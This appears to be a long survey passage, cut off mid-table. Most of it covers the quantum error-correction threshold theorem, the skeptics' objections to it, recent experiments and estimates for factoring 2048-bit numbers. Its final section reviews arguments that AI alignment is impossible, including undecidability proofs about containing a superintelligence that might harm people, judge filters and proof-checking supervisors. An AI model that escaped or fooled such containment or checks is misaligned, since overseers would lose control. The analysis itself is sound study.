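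The proof must account for single interactions that damage two qubits at once. Two faults in the same step can therefore have a joint amplitude of order η, the sum in the condition, instead of η². The effective amplitude per fault is then about √η. The best proven threshold for such amplitudes was about 10⁻⁵, so η₀ is only about 10⁻¹⁰.

That value is too strict to be of practical use because it limits the error amplitude to about 10⁻¹⁰ per gate. Even if the errors of a billion gates all reinforced one another, their total amplitude would be only about 0.1, giving a 1% chance of failure without any correction. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill called the estimate discouraging but probably much too pessimistic, because the proof assumes that all harmful combinations of faults reinforce one another. Their result shows that neither long memory nor long-range interaction is an obstacle in principle.

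Preskill gave a more general condition in 2012, which requires noise terms that act on many qubits at once, or on widely separated qubits, to weaken rapidly as the number of qubits or the distance grows. The mathematician Gil Kalai, whose objections partly prompted that paper, calls this rapid weakening "precisely the physically questionable part".

### Kalai: entangled qubits share their errors

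Kalai, a retired Hebrew University professor who now teaches at Reichman University, has argued since 2005 that quantum computers cannot work. He first asked what kind of noise would defeat error correction, and in 2006 he proposed a law under which noise would do so. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, his September 2026 paper, gives the law's current form. Under this conjecture, whenever two physical qubits are entangled, the noise includes an event that completely randomizes both of them together. For fully entangled pairs, the probability of this event is comparable to that of the same error in a two-qubit gate.

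Standard theory already expects correlated errors when a gate acts on two qubits directly. The disagreement is about qubits that become entangled indirectly. For example, a computer can apply one gate to qubits 1 and 2 and another to qubits 2 and 3, then measure qubit 2. This leaves qubits 1 and 3 entangled, although they never interacted. Suppose each gate randomizes its two qubits with probability t = 0.5%. In the standard model, a correlated error on qubits 1 and 3 requires both gates to fail, which happens with probability t², or 0.0025%. Kalai predicts a probability near 0.5%.

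This would be fatal for large codes, in which measuring the other qubits can leave almost any two entangled. Kalai illustrates it with a simple model in which noise hits each qubit with probability 2t/3 and any given pair together with probability t/3. He proves that, however many qubits there are, the probability that noise hits at least a fraction s of them in the same round is at least about

t(1 − 2s) / (3(1 − s))

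for any s below one half. With t = 0.5%, noise hits at least 30% of the qubits about once in a thousand rounds. If the errors were independent, the chance of this in a block of 1,000 qubits would be less than 10⁻¹⁰⁰. About half of the randomized qubits end up flipped, so the burst flips about 15% of the block, more than the toric code can tolerate even with perfect checks. A larger code would not help.

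Kalai reached his conjecture by working backwards from the assumption that error correction fails, rather than deriving it from known physics, and he writes that he did not see it as a reason for people to change their views. His intuition is that entangling two systems requires a physical interaction, which exposes both to the same noise. Critics object that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that it need not depend on entanglement directly, because the processes that create entanglement also produce the correlated noise. In the three-qubit example, however, each gate acts on only one of the two final qubits, so his reply requires some mechanism that nobody has identified.

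Another objection is that for large entangled states, the conjectured noise would look like a random transformation of the whole machine, which ordinary physical interactions do not produce. Kalai accepts this but concludes that such states cannot exist with the low noise that error correction needs. This is consistent but gives no independent reason to believe the conjecture. Some of his early papers included a similar law for classical systems, but he acknowledges that ordinary computers are counterexamples to it.

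The conjecture's main strength is that experiments can test it, and three or four qubits are enough. Experimenters would run the indirect gate on 16 known inputs, reconstruct its noise from the outputs, and see whether the joint error is close to t or t². With larger codes, they could measure how often noise hits two distant qubits in the same round. If each qubit has an error with probability p, the standard model predicts a joint error rate of about p² for most pairs, while Kalai predicts a fixed fraction of p. He says no single experiment could prove the conjecture, but experiments could refute specific versions of it.

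Kalai's second argument uses only standard noise. He and Guy Kindler argued in 2014 that noise makes the output of certain quantum devices simple enough for an ordinary computer to imitate. From this Kalai infers that devices without error correction cannot reach quantum supremacy, the point at which a quantum device outperforms classical computers. He also infers that these devices cannot lead to good error correction, which he thinks requires even less noise. He repeated the argument in 2025 in *The Argument Against Quantum Computers, the Quantum Laws of Nature*. In April 2026, he told Boger, an executive at the quantum computing company QuEra, that efforts to reduce gate errors "will hit a wall" before they reach quantum supremacy.

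The argument is weakest where it infers a limit on how far engineers can reduce noise. It draws this from a result about what devices can compute at a fixed noise level, which does not imply that engineers can't build less noisy devices. Kalai told Boger that Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy would directly refute this argument if it held up, but that he considers the experiment inconclusive. He also said that error-correction experiments were not yet strong enough to refute either of his arguments.

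The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail* (July 2026), considers the first argument refuted too. In the comments, he wrote that Kalai had predicted damaging correlations at 50 to 100 qubits and that experiments had found none. His evidence is that the fidelity of a whole circuit, a measure of how close its output is to the ideal one, matches the product of the fidelities of its gates. Kalai replied that fidelity mainly reflects the chance that no error occurred. He is right, because an error that hits one qubit can lower the fidelity as much as one that hits all of them, so the pattern of errors is a better test.

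### Dyakonov and Levin: too many parameters, too much precision

The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov objects that a quantum computer has too many continuous parameters for anyone to control. In *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), he pointed out that describing the state of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ numbers. But engineers control the gates and don't have to set each of these numbers. A two-qubit gate has at most 15 adjustable parameters, so a circuit of a million gates has at most 15 million.

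Those parameters are also continuous, and no real gate will have exactly the intended values. Codes deal with this by turning small inaccuracies into whole flips, and the precision they require stays the same however long the computation is. Dyakonov also complained that theorists list idealized assumptions without saying how precisely a machine has to meet each one. Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill's condition specifies this for unwanted interactions, but the proven tolerances for systematic errors are still far stricter than hardware can meet. Dyakonov's objection is therefore about engineering, and experiments can test it by measuring whether larger codes work with real, imprecise gates.

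Leonid Levin, one of the founders of computational complexity theory, thinks the quantum circuit model ignores how much precision a quantum computer would need. An equal superposition of all the states of 1,000 qubits has amplitudes of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and nobody has tested a physical law to anywhere near that many decimal places. Levin compares Shor's algorithm to an earlier factoring method by Adi Shamir, which takes very few steps if a machine can multiply integers of any length in one step. Nobody takes Shamir's method as evidence that factoring is easy, because real machines need more time to multiply longer integers.

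A quantum computer does not need amplitudes that are correct to hundreds of digits. If every amplitude is off by 1% of its own size, the probability of any result changes by at most about one percentage point. Later steps do not magnify the error, because quantum evolution preserves the overlap between states. Quantum mechanics does have to hold for tiny amplitudes, but a thousand separate atoms, each in an equal superposition, already have joint amplitudes this small. Levin's objection therefore holds only if quantum mechanics fails specifically for large entangled states. Such a failure would be an obstacle in principle, and experiments on larger entangled states would test for it, but nobody has found evidence of one.

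In *The different forms of quantum computing skepticism* (2017), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggests that some skeptics think quantum computers are physically impossible in large part because they believe factoring is hard. That belief gives them a motive to look for an obstacle, but it does not identify one.

### Alicki: thermodynamics

The physicist Robert Alicki argued that the theorem's assumptions conflict with thermodynamics. In 2006, he, Daniel Lidar and Paolo Zanardi argued that standard fault-tolerance theory combined three assumptions that may not be compatible: fast gates, a constant supply of cold ancillas and an environment without memory. An environment appears to have no memory only over periods longer than its own reaction time, so its memory will affect any gate faster than that.

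This was a good objection to the noise model in the early proofs, but the 2005 extensions had already removed the assumption that the environment has no memory. However, those extensions require an upper bound on the strength of each interaction, and common models of heat baths, including the one Unruh used, have no such bound. Hui Khoon Ng and Preskill later proved a threshold theorem for these baths that instead places a condition on the spectrum of the noise. Error correction still needs cold ancillas, but thermodynamics allows them to be cooled if energy is supplied.

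In two earlier papers, Alicki relied on a version of the time-energy uncertainty principle under which measuring an energy more precisely takes proportionally longer. Shor's algorithm is a counterexample. It measures a comparable property of repeated multiplication with exponential precision in polynomial time, because squaring a number k times gives the same result as multiplying 2ᵏ copies of it together. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov showed that such shortcuts are closely connected to violations of the principle, and they regard its universal form as a misconception. Kalai suggests that the principle might still hold in practice if large quantum computers are impossible. It would then follow from that impossibility, so it cannot serve as evidence for it.

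### Hagar and the burden of proof

In *Peter Shor Saved Quantum Computing. Nobody Read the Fine Print*, the philosopher of physics Amit Hagar writes that the threshold theorem changed the question from one of principle to one of degree, and that its caveats then disappeared from press releases because "caveats do not raise money". In the comments on Aaronson's July 2026 post, he argued that the theorem's assumptions about noise do not follow from quantum mechanics and that researchers should check them instead of taking them for granted. He is right that they do not follow, and he does not claim that quantum computers are impossible. Aaronson replied that, given what physicists know, it would still be "shocking and revolutionary" if large quantum computers turned out to be impossible.

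Hagar proposed a test in which experimenters would run a single qubit for a long time, without the usual techniques for canceling slow noise, and record how its errors are correlated over time. He expects the correlations to fall as a power law, much more slowly than an exponential. But such a result would not contradict the theorem, because Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill allow the environment to have an indefinitely long memory if its interaction with the qubits is weak enough. A test on one qubit also cannot detect correlations between qubits, which are the greater danger to a code.

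Aaronson argues that the burden of proof lies with the skeptics. If no quantum system can ever outperform classical computers, there must be an efficient way to simulate every realistic quantum system on a classical computer, and nobody knows of one. This is a strong point against Kalai, who calls it fair but replies that we can have reason to believe an efficient method exists without knowing what it is. Aaronson's argument is weaker against someone who only doubts that engineers will ever control enough qubits well enough.

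Kalai proposed that supporters should show that the engineering obstacles to good error correction can be overcome, and skeptics should show that those obstacles reflect physical limits. In a comment on Aaronson's *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”*, the quantum computing researcher Craig Gidney warned that ordinary errors in current machines could hide a rarer and more dangerous kind. He said he would declare victory over the skeptics when the error rate reached about one in 10¹² basic logical operations, and he put the chance that at least one group will achieve this before 2030 at more than 90%.

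## Experiments that tested error suppression

No physical qubit comes close to Gidney's target of one error in 10¹² logical operations. Only large codes could reach it, so experimenters first had to show that larger codes make fewer errors. The threshold theorem predicts more than that. Below the threshold, each increase in a code's size should cut the logical error rate by about the same factor. For the surface code, this factor is

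Λ = ε_d / ε_(d+2)

where ε_d is the logical error rate per round of checks at distance d. According to the surface code's scaling formula, Λ is roughly the threshold divided by the physical error rate. If Λ is below one, a larger code does harm. If it is 2, ten steps up in distance reduce errors about a thousandfold, and if it is 10, they reduce errors ten-billionfold.

*Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) looks for a Λ that stays above one and roughly constant over a range of distances, because a rarer kind of error may dominate in larger codes even if Λ is above one between two sizes.

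### How a memory experiment measures Λ

The standard test stores one logical qubit and does nothing else with it:

1. The machine sets the data qubits to known states, which gives the logical qubit a known value.
2. It runs the checks for N rounds and records every result.
3. It measures all the data qubits, which ends the run.
4. The decoder uses all the results to work out the logical value, and the experimenters compare it with the starting value.

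The machine repeats this many thousands of times for several values of N. If each round flips the logical value with probability ε, the final value is wrong with probability

(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴺ)/2

The probability of reading out the wrong logical state after N cycles of error correction is about Nε at first and levels off at one half, when the stored information is lost. Fitting this curve to the data gives ε, the logical error rate per cycle. Some runs store a 0 or a 1 and others store |+⟩ or |−⟩, because a code that corrected only bit flips would protect 0 and 1 but not |+⟩ and |−⟩.

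### The first demonstrations

In *Experimental Quantum Error Correction* (1998), David Cory, Laflamme, Knill, Zurek and colleagues carried out the three-qubit phase-flip code, using atomic nuclei in the molecules of a liquid as qubits. They controlled the spins of the nuclei with radio pulses, a method called nuclear magnetic resonance. Correction preserved the state as calculated. The experiment could not test the threshold theorem, because the method measures only an average over a vast number of molecules and cannot keep measuring and replacing the ancillas in each one.

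Twenty-five years later, Google Quantum AI compared two sizes of surface code in *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* (2023). A distance-5 code had an error rate of 2.91% per round, and distance-3 codes averaged 3.03%, so Λ was only about 1.04. The group also found that a high-energy impact caused a burst of errors across the chip about every 10 seconds. In long repetition codes, these bursts kept the logical error rate from falling below about 10⁻⁶.

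### A surface code below the threshold

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) reported a much clearer result from Google's next chip, which had 105 superconducting qubits. The largest code, at distance 7, used 101 of them: 49 held data, 48 were ancillas for the checks, and four removed leakage, in which a qubit ends up in a state other than 0 and 1. For comparison, the team also ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes within the same area, so the result did not depend on one unusually good patch of the chip.

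The logical error rate fell by a factor, Λ, of 2.14 ± 0.02 each time the code distance increased by two, reaching 0.143% ± 0.003% per round at distance 7. With a second decoder, Λ was 2.04 and the distance-7 error rate was 0.171%. The logical qubit kept its state for 291 microseconds on average, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit in the code (119 microseconds). A typical physical qubit lasted 85 microseconds.

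The team also located the threshold directly by adding errors of adjustable strength, in the form of small rotations, the kind of imprecision that had worried Landauer and Dyakonov. As the noise rose, the larger codes lost their advantage. The three code distances performed equally when each check's result changed in about 20% of rounds, and above that level larger codes did worse. In normal operation, the results changed in about 8% of rounds.

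Below the crossing, logical errors fell more slowly than the scaling formula predicts, with an exponent about 80% of its ideal value. The team suspects that correlated errors cause the difference. In its model of a similar 72-qubit chip, leakage and stray interactions between qubits accounted for about 17% of the errors that limit Λ, but the model still predicted a Λ 20% higher than the one observed. Removing leakage from the data qubits in every round raised Λ by 35%.

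The 72-qubit chip also met two requirements for a long computation. Λ between distances 3 and 5 stayed near 2.2 in 16 runs over 15 hours. A real-time decoder kept up with a distance-5 code for a million rounds of 1.1 microseconds each, returning its answer about 63 microseconds after the last data arrived. It was less accurate than a slower decoder run after the experiment, but Λ was still 2.0.

### Rare bursts of correlated errors

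A distance-7 code fails too often to reveal very rare events. The Google team therefore ran a repetition code of distance 29, which corrects only one type of error but reaches a large distance with few qubits. The machine completed 2 × 10¹⁰ rounds in five and a half hours. Between distances 5 and 11, the error rate fell by a factor of 8.4 at each step. Beyond distance 15 the improvement slowed, and the error rate levelled off at about 10⁻¹⁰ per round.

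Two kinds of event caused this floor. In the milder kind, one or two checks became noisy for tens or hundreds of rounds. In the more serious kind, errors jumped at once across about 30 neighboring qubits and faded over about 0.4 milliseconds. The chip had six of these bursts, about one an hour. Redesigned superconducting junctions had largely solved the earlier problem of impacts every 10 seconds, but the team did not know what caused the new bursts.

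If bursts strike in proportion to area, a machine with a million such qubits would have about four a second. A burst can cover half of a repetition code, which is a line of qubits. Large surface codes might survive bursts because they are two-dimensional, so a cluster of 30 qubits is only five or six across. No surface code has yet been big enough to test this idea.

### Other machines, and the current record

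Other groups have since confirmed the effect on superconducting chips. Jian-Wei Pan's group in China reported a surface code below the threshold in 2025. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) used an IBM processor that is publicly available over the internet. Raising the code distance from 3 to 6 cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.2 for one type of stored state and 2.4 for the other. This gives a Λ of about 1.7 to 1.8, somewhat below Google's.

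The lowest error rate so far, 0.0005%, comes from Helios, a Quantinuum machine that uses 98 trapped ions as qubits (Hughes, *'A new record in quantum error correction'*, November 2026). *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used color codes, a family whose smallest member is Steane's seven-qubit code. Any two ions in Helios can interact, so all the Clifford gates on these codes can be transversal.

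| Distance | Qubits, including ancillas | Runs of 20 rounds | Failed runs | Error per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The fitted Λ is 12, with an uncertainty of two or three. The error rate fell by a factor of about 14 at the first step and 8 at the second, but the last figure is based on three failures, too few to tell whether Λ is steady. At the Λ measured on Google's chip, that chip would need a code of roughly 1,000 qubits to reach the same error rate. But a round of checks takes a few milliseconds with ions, thousands of times longer than on Google's chip.

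Much of the improvement came from dealing with leakage, the problem that Plenio and Knight had raised in the 1990s. Lasers push leaked ions back into the two states that store the qubit while the machine is cooling its ions, so this takes no extra time. This method cut the logical error rate to a quarter at distance 3 and an eighth at distance 5, compared with removing leakage by swapping qubits alone.

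Each check result was correlated only with results from the same round and the rounds next to it, so there was no sign of noise correlated over many rounds. The low failure rate also counts against the simplest version of Kalai's conjecture. With a gate error of 0.05%, a little below the estimate from Helios's gates, noise in his model would hit at least 30% of the qubits about once in 10,000 rounds. That would be 11 or more of the 37 data qubits, which should often defeat a code that corrects three errors, but the code failed only about once in 200,000 rounds. The experimenters did not design this as a test of his conjecture, and he could choose different numbers.

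Neutral atoms, which lasers hold in place and move around, are the third leading type of hardware. A team including Dolev Bluvstein found an error rate of 0.62% per round at distance 5, 2.14 times lower than at distance 3. This factor matches Google's Λ by coincidence. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) notes that the atom figure compares two codes over only four rounds and uses information about which atoms the machine lost, while Google's comes from a fit to long memory experiments. According to the review *Neutral atom quantum computing* (2026), the largest atom experiment used up to 96 logical qubits at distance 4.

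The number of logical qubits means little unless the code distance is known. Infleqtion ran 30 logical qubits in 80 atoms, but Ivezic (2026) notes in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* that the code has distance 2. Such a code can detect an error but not locate it, so the run has to be discarded. If each step has a 1% chance of causing a discard, only about one run in 23,000 completes 1,000 steps.

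### Logical gates

A memory experiment shows only that a code can protect idle data. Lavasani and colleagues also tested gates, by applying long random sequences of two-qubit Clifford operations that should cancel out and measuring how often they didn't. Each operation failed with probability 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ without a code, 7 × 10⁻⁴ with a distance-3 code and 7 × 10⁻⁵ with a distance-5 code. The longest sequences had 209 random operations and 29 rounds of correction.

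Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, encoded two logical qubits in 20 of Helios's ions with a distance-6 code. Many of the code's logical gates need only single-qubit gates and a relabeling of the ions. Operations on the two logical qubits failed with probability 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.2 × 10⁻³ for bare ions, and the team discarded no runs.

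Gates are harder on a flat chip, where a qubit can interact only with its neighbors and so cannot easily reach the matching qubit in another block. Researchers instead use lattice surgery, which measures whether the logical values of two blocks agree by adding checks along their border for a few rounds. A series of such measurements works as a controlled-NOT gate. *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026) demonstrated lattice surgery with two distance-3 codes, whose error rates of about 3% to 4% per round were far higher than Google's. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) then combined such operations into the controlled-NOT, Hadamard and phase gates that generate the Clifford group, on a 107-qubit chip and without discarding runs.

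### Magic states

Magic states are ancillas that supply gates outside the Clifford group. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek's threshold proof used the magic state cos(π/8)|0⟩ + sin(π/8)|1⟩, which a Hadamard gate leaves unchanged. A computer can therefore test a noisy copy by putting it in the seven-qubit code and measuring whether the logical Hadamard gate leaves it unchanged. It starts again if the state fails this test or any check finds an error. Otherwise, it moves the state into a larger code. This method is called magic state cultivation.

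Rosenfeld, Gidney and colleagues first demonstrated magic state cultivation on a Google chip, in *Magic state cultivation on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025). Cultivation cut the magic state's error rate by a factor of 40, to about one in 10,000, and kept 8% of attempts. In November 2026, Liao, Schutzman and colleagues demonstrated it on an IBM chip, in *Magic state cultivation with lattice-surgery escape on superconducting hardware*. They kept 25% of attempts and counted six errors in about 300,000 accepted states, or one in 50,000. They attribute much of the improvement to better hardware.

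That figure applies to the state in the small code, before Liao and colleagues used lattice surgery to move it into a distance-5 surface code. Ten rounds after the move, its fidelity was above 0.99 only in the 5% of runs in which the decoder was most confident. Moving and storing the state therefore causes far more error than preparing it.

No experiment has yet combined all the parts of a fault-tolerant computation below the threshold. Lavasani and colleagues name a full circuit of Clifford and non-Clifford gates, decoded in real time, as the next step. They decoded their results afterwards, although three of their decoders were fast enough to keep up with the ions. According to Quantum.world's *The Daily · Saturday 21 November 2026* (2026), Quantinuum and the bank JPMorganChase ran complete optimization and linear-algebra algorithms on up to 12 logical qubits, using fault-tolerant components,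 but did not establish that the whole computation was fault-tolerant.

### The machine needed to factor a 2048-bit number

Most estimates of the resources a useful quantum computer would need are for breaking RSA encryption with 2048-bit numbers, which are five times as long as the number in Haroche and Raimond's example. In 2021, Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that this would take 20 million physical qubits, and in 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to less than a million. Both estimates are based on surface codes.

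Better codes have further reduced the number of qubits needed. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses low-density parity-check codes and needs fewer than 100,000 qubits with an error rate of 0.1%, if the computation can take a month. The latest full design is in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, October 2026). A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that stores its state in an oscillating electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer and phase flips only slightly more common, so the code mostly has to correct phase flips.

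| Estimate | Codes | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2021 | surface codes | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | surface codes | under 1 million | 5 days |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | low-density parity-check codes | under 100,000 | 1 month |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, faster version | low-density parity-check codes | 400,000 | 1 day |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | low-density parity-check codes on cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

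The designs with the fewest qubits depend on the most optimistic assumptions about hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that a qubit suffers a bit flip only about once in 100 years, far longer than anyone has measured. They estimate that their design would need about 45,000 qubits if bit flips came once an hour. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives an even lower qubit count for neutral atoms, but the computation would take longer. It estimates that a machine with 26,000 atoms would take a few days to break a common form of elliptic-curve encryption, and 10 to 100 times longer to factor a 2048-bit number.

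Estimates for superconducting qubits like today's remain in the hundreds of thousands. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, calculate that fewer than half a million qubits would break the encryption behind Bitcoin in minutes, because its keys are much shorter than RSA keys. The algorithms are also still improving. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (November 2026) used a large language model to search for more efficient factoring circuits.

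In March 2026, the most advanced processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits, about a hundredth of the number the cat-qubit design needs and less than a thousandth of the number in Gidney's 2025 estimate. The gap in logical error rates is wider. The cat-qubit design uses 1,433 logical qubits and runs for 7.84 hours at a million rounds a second. That gives about 4 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error, so each logical qubit would need an error rate of around 10⁻¹⁴ per round. Helios has a logical error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and Google's 2024 chip has one of 1.4 × 10⁻³.

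Better hardware would close this gap faster than bigger codes would. With Google's Λ of 2.14, a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁴ would take a distance of 75, or about 11,000 physical qubits for each logical one. By the scaling formula, halving the physical error rate would reduce the distance to 39 and the number of qubits to about 3,000. With Helios's Λ of 12, fewer than 1,000 would be enough. All three figures assume that Λ stays constant and that rare bursts of errors don't stop the logical error rate from falling first, as they did at 10⁻¹⁰ in Google's repetition code.

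The size of the numbers that quantum computers have factored is a poor measure of progress, because factoring needs billions of reliable operations and error correction has to work well first. Skeptics often point out that these numbers are tiny. Aaronson, in *Before we start on quantum*, compares this to dismissing the Manhattan Project in 1944 because it had not yet produced even a small nuclear explosion. Pappalardo and colleagues propose an intermediate goal, a 512-bit version of a related problem that uses all the same components. It would need about 6,700 of their cat qubits for 21 minutes.

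### Haroche and Raimond's ratio today

On Google's 2024 chip, a qubit relaxes after about 68 microseconds and operations take tens to hundreds of nanoseconds, so R, the ratio of relaxation time to operation time, is around 1,000. Without correction, that is far too low even for Haroche and Raimond's four-bit example. Factoring a 2048-bit number would require an R of at least 10¹², based on multiplying the cat-qubit design's 1,433 logical qubits by its 760 million Toffoli gates. That is far above Haroche and Raimond's ceiling for ordinary optical gates.

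They were therefore right about machines without error correction. At Helios's error rate for bare ions, a sequence of 1,000 two-qubit operations has about a 39% chance of finishing without an error, and one of 10,000 has almost none. With the distance-5 code, a sequence of about 14,000 operations has the same 39% chance. That is still a tiny fraction of what factoring needs, but it contradicts their prediction that correction circuits would become exceedingly difficult to use beyond a few gates. They had expected the dispute to be settled in perhaps a decade, but it took 28 years for an experiment to show clearly that a larger code makes fewer errors.

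## Arguments that AI alignment is impossible in principle

AI alignment, getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, has two parts. Outer alignment means stating the intended goal correctly, and inner alignment means making sure the system pursues that goal.

Some authors argue that no amount of engineering could solve this problem. They start from mathematical theorems, many of them correct, but the theorems rule out very different things. A theorem might rule out:

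- a universal checker that can tell, for any program at all, whether it is safe
- a perfect guarantee, with no chance of harm
- a system that satisfies every value of every person at once
- any adequate system, meaning one that is both useful and safe enough to be worth building

Alignment is impossible only if no adequate system can exist. Under the other three results, developers could still build one particular system that is safe enough.

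### No program can check every other program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. Suppose such a tester existed. A second program could take the text of any program, use the tester to check whether that program stops when given its own text, then run forever if the result is yes and stop if it is no. When the second program is given its own text, the tester's result is wrong either way, so the tester cannot exist.

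Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than the brightest humans. They assume that it can run any program and that it can do at least one thing that harms people. Their proof takes any program T with any input I and builds a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I, isolated from the outside world.
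2. Do something that harms people.

For any program T, one can write a new program that harms people if and only if T stops. A perfect test for harm would therefore reveal whether T stops, and Turing proved that no test can do this for every program. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result to any question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program is aligned is a question of this type.

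Alfonseca and colleagues use a strict definition of containment to conclude that nobody can contain a superintelligence. The control system must stop the AI whenever it would do harm and let it run whenever it would not. This definition excludes a system that also blocks some harmless actions because it cannot be sure about them, which is what a cautious engineer would build. Rice's theorem allows a checker that answers either "proved safe" or "not proved" to be right every time it answers "proved safe", but such a checker will fail to approve some safe programs.

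The proof also shows that the ability to run any program does not by itself make an AI's harmlessness undecidable. In its first step, T runs in isolation, and Alfonseca and colleagues assume that this harms nobody, whatever T is. Harm becomes undecidable only because the second step makes a harmful action depend on whether T stops, and engineers can choose not to build that connection. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses theorems by Turing and Kurt Gödel to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. The isolated machine is a counterexample to the strongest reading of this claim, because its harmlessness is decidable even though many other questions about it are not.

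Alfonseca and colleagues give the busy beaver as an example of an undecidable problem. The busy beaver of a given size is the simple abstract machine that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no algorithm can identify it for every size. In 2021 they noted that about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved, and in 2024 an online collaboration settled them all with a computer-checked proof. Undecidability means that no single method works for every case, but people can still solve particular cases.

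The first version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment itself impossible. The 2021 version says that "total containment" is impossible and concedes that approximate methods might, at best, make the error rate as small as desired, though never zero. Alfonseca and colleagues still reject limiting AI to types of program that people can verify, arguing that a superintelligence needs a general-purpose programming language, powerful sensors and the state of the world as its input. But programmers routinely write simple, provable programs in general-purpose languages. Whether a very capable AI could also be provable is an open question that their theorem does not answer.

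### Systems that are easy to check

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the theorem but conclude that developers should build alignment in from the start instead of trying to verify an arbitrary AI afterwards. If developers start with components proved to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment, every resulting system is aligned, and there are infinitely many such systems.

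Their main example is a filter. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input, so it always stops. Suppose another program, the judge, can determine whether an answer is acceptable for a given input. The designers place the judge between the network and the world, where it passes on acceptable answers and replaces all others with a harmless default. The combined system never gives an unacceptable answer, and nobody has to predict what the network will do. Checking every input in advance would also work in theory, but a network that takes 1,000-bit inputs has about 10³⁰¹ possible inputs.

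The guarantee can fail if an AI agent runs the network in a loop until it decides its task is finished, because the loop may never end. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps.

They acknowledge that stopping makes alignment checkable but does not make a system aligned. The filter is also only as good as its judge, and they assume that someone has written a correct one. Writing a correct judge is easy if the AI only has to avoid printing certain chemical formulas. If the AI runs a company, the judge has to foresee the consequences of the AI's decisions, including harm from a series of decisions that each look harmless. The filter therefore answers the claim that undecidability makes inner alignment impossible, but it moves most of the difficulty to outer alignment.

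In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replied to Melo and colleagues. He agrees that an exhaustive search can check any one finite system. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property holds in every finite system. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a general AI needs this broader guarantee because it may rewrite itself into a configuration that nobody has checked.

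Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a general method. A particular proof can still cover infinitely many cases. For example, a proof can show that a sorting program works for lists of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita also studied self-modification. He proved that for certain update rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next update will preserve its safety. He concludes that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing, and he doesn't consider such a system general.

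This conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose version t of a program doubles every whole number up to t and returns 2t for anything larger. The program never stops changing, because each version computes something new, but one line of algebra proves that every version returns only even numbers. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem requires that the update rule would ruin some other programs, and the proof works even if it would. He also notes that his result does not show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

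Gumbau Mezquita further argues that other AIs cannot solve the problem by supervising the first one, because any supervisor able to check a general AI must itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But a checker can be much simpler than the system it checks. For example, a system could accept only updates that come with a formal proof of safety, and a small, unchanging program could check the proofs. He regards methods like this as a sacrifice, because the system has to give up every update it cannot prove safe.

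His result about testing is harder to avoid. If a method examines only how a system behaves on a finite set of inputs, someone can build a system that passes every test and misbehaves on other inputs. This matters because developers rely heavily on testing, but it doesn't apply to methods that examine the program itself. For example, reading a one-line program can be enough to prove that it always returns zero, which no number of tests can do.

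### The cost of agreeing on values

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, argues that alignment requires a minimum amount of communication. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and information and have to agree about M objectives. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents exchange messages until any two agents' estimates of each objective's average score differ by at most ε, with at most a small probability δ of failure.

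The agents cooperate, reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so real agents should find the task harder. Even so, Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every method needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M N² log(1/ε)

The total grows with N² because every pair of agents has to agree. He does not give the constant factor. The table uses a factor of one, base 2 logarithms and agreement to within 0.01, so log(1/ε) is about 6.6.

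| Case | Objectives | Agents | Minimum number of bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer and one AI | 100 | 2 | 2,700 |
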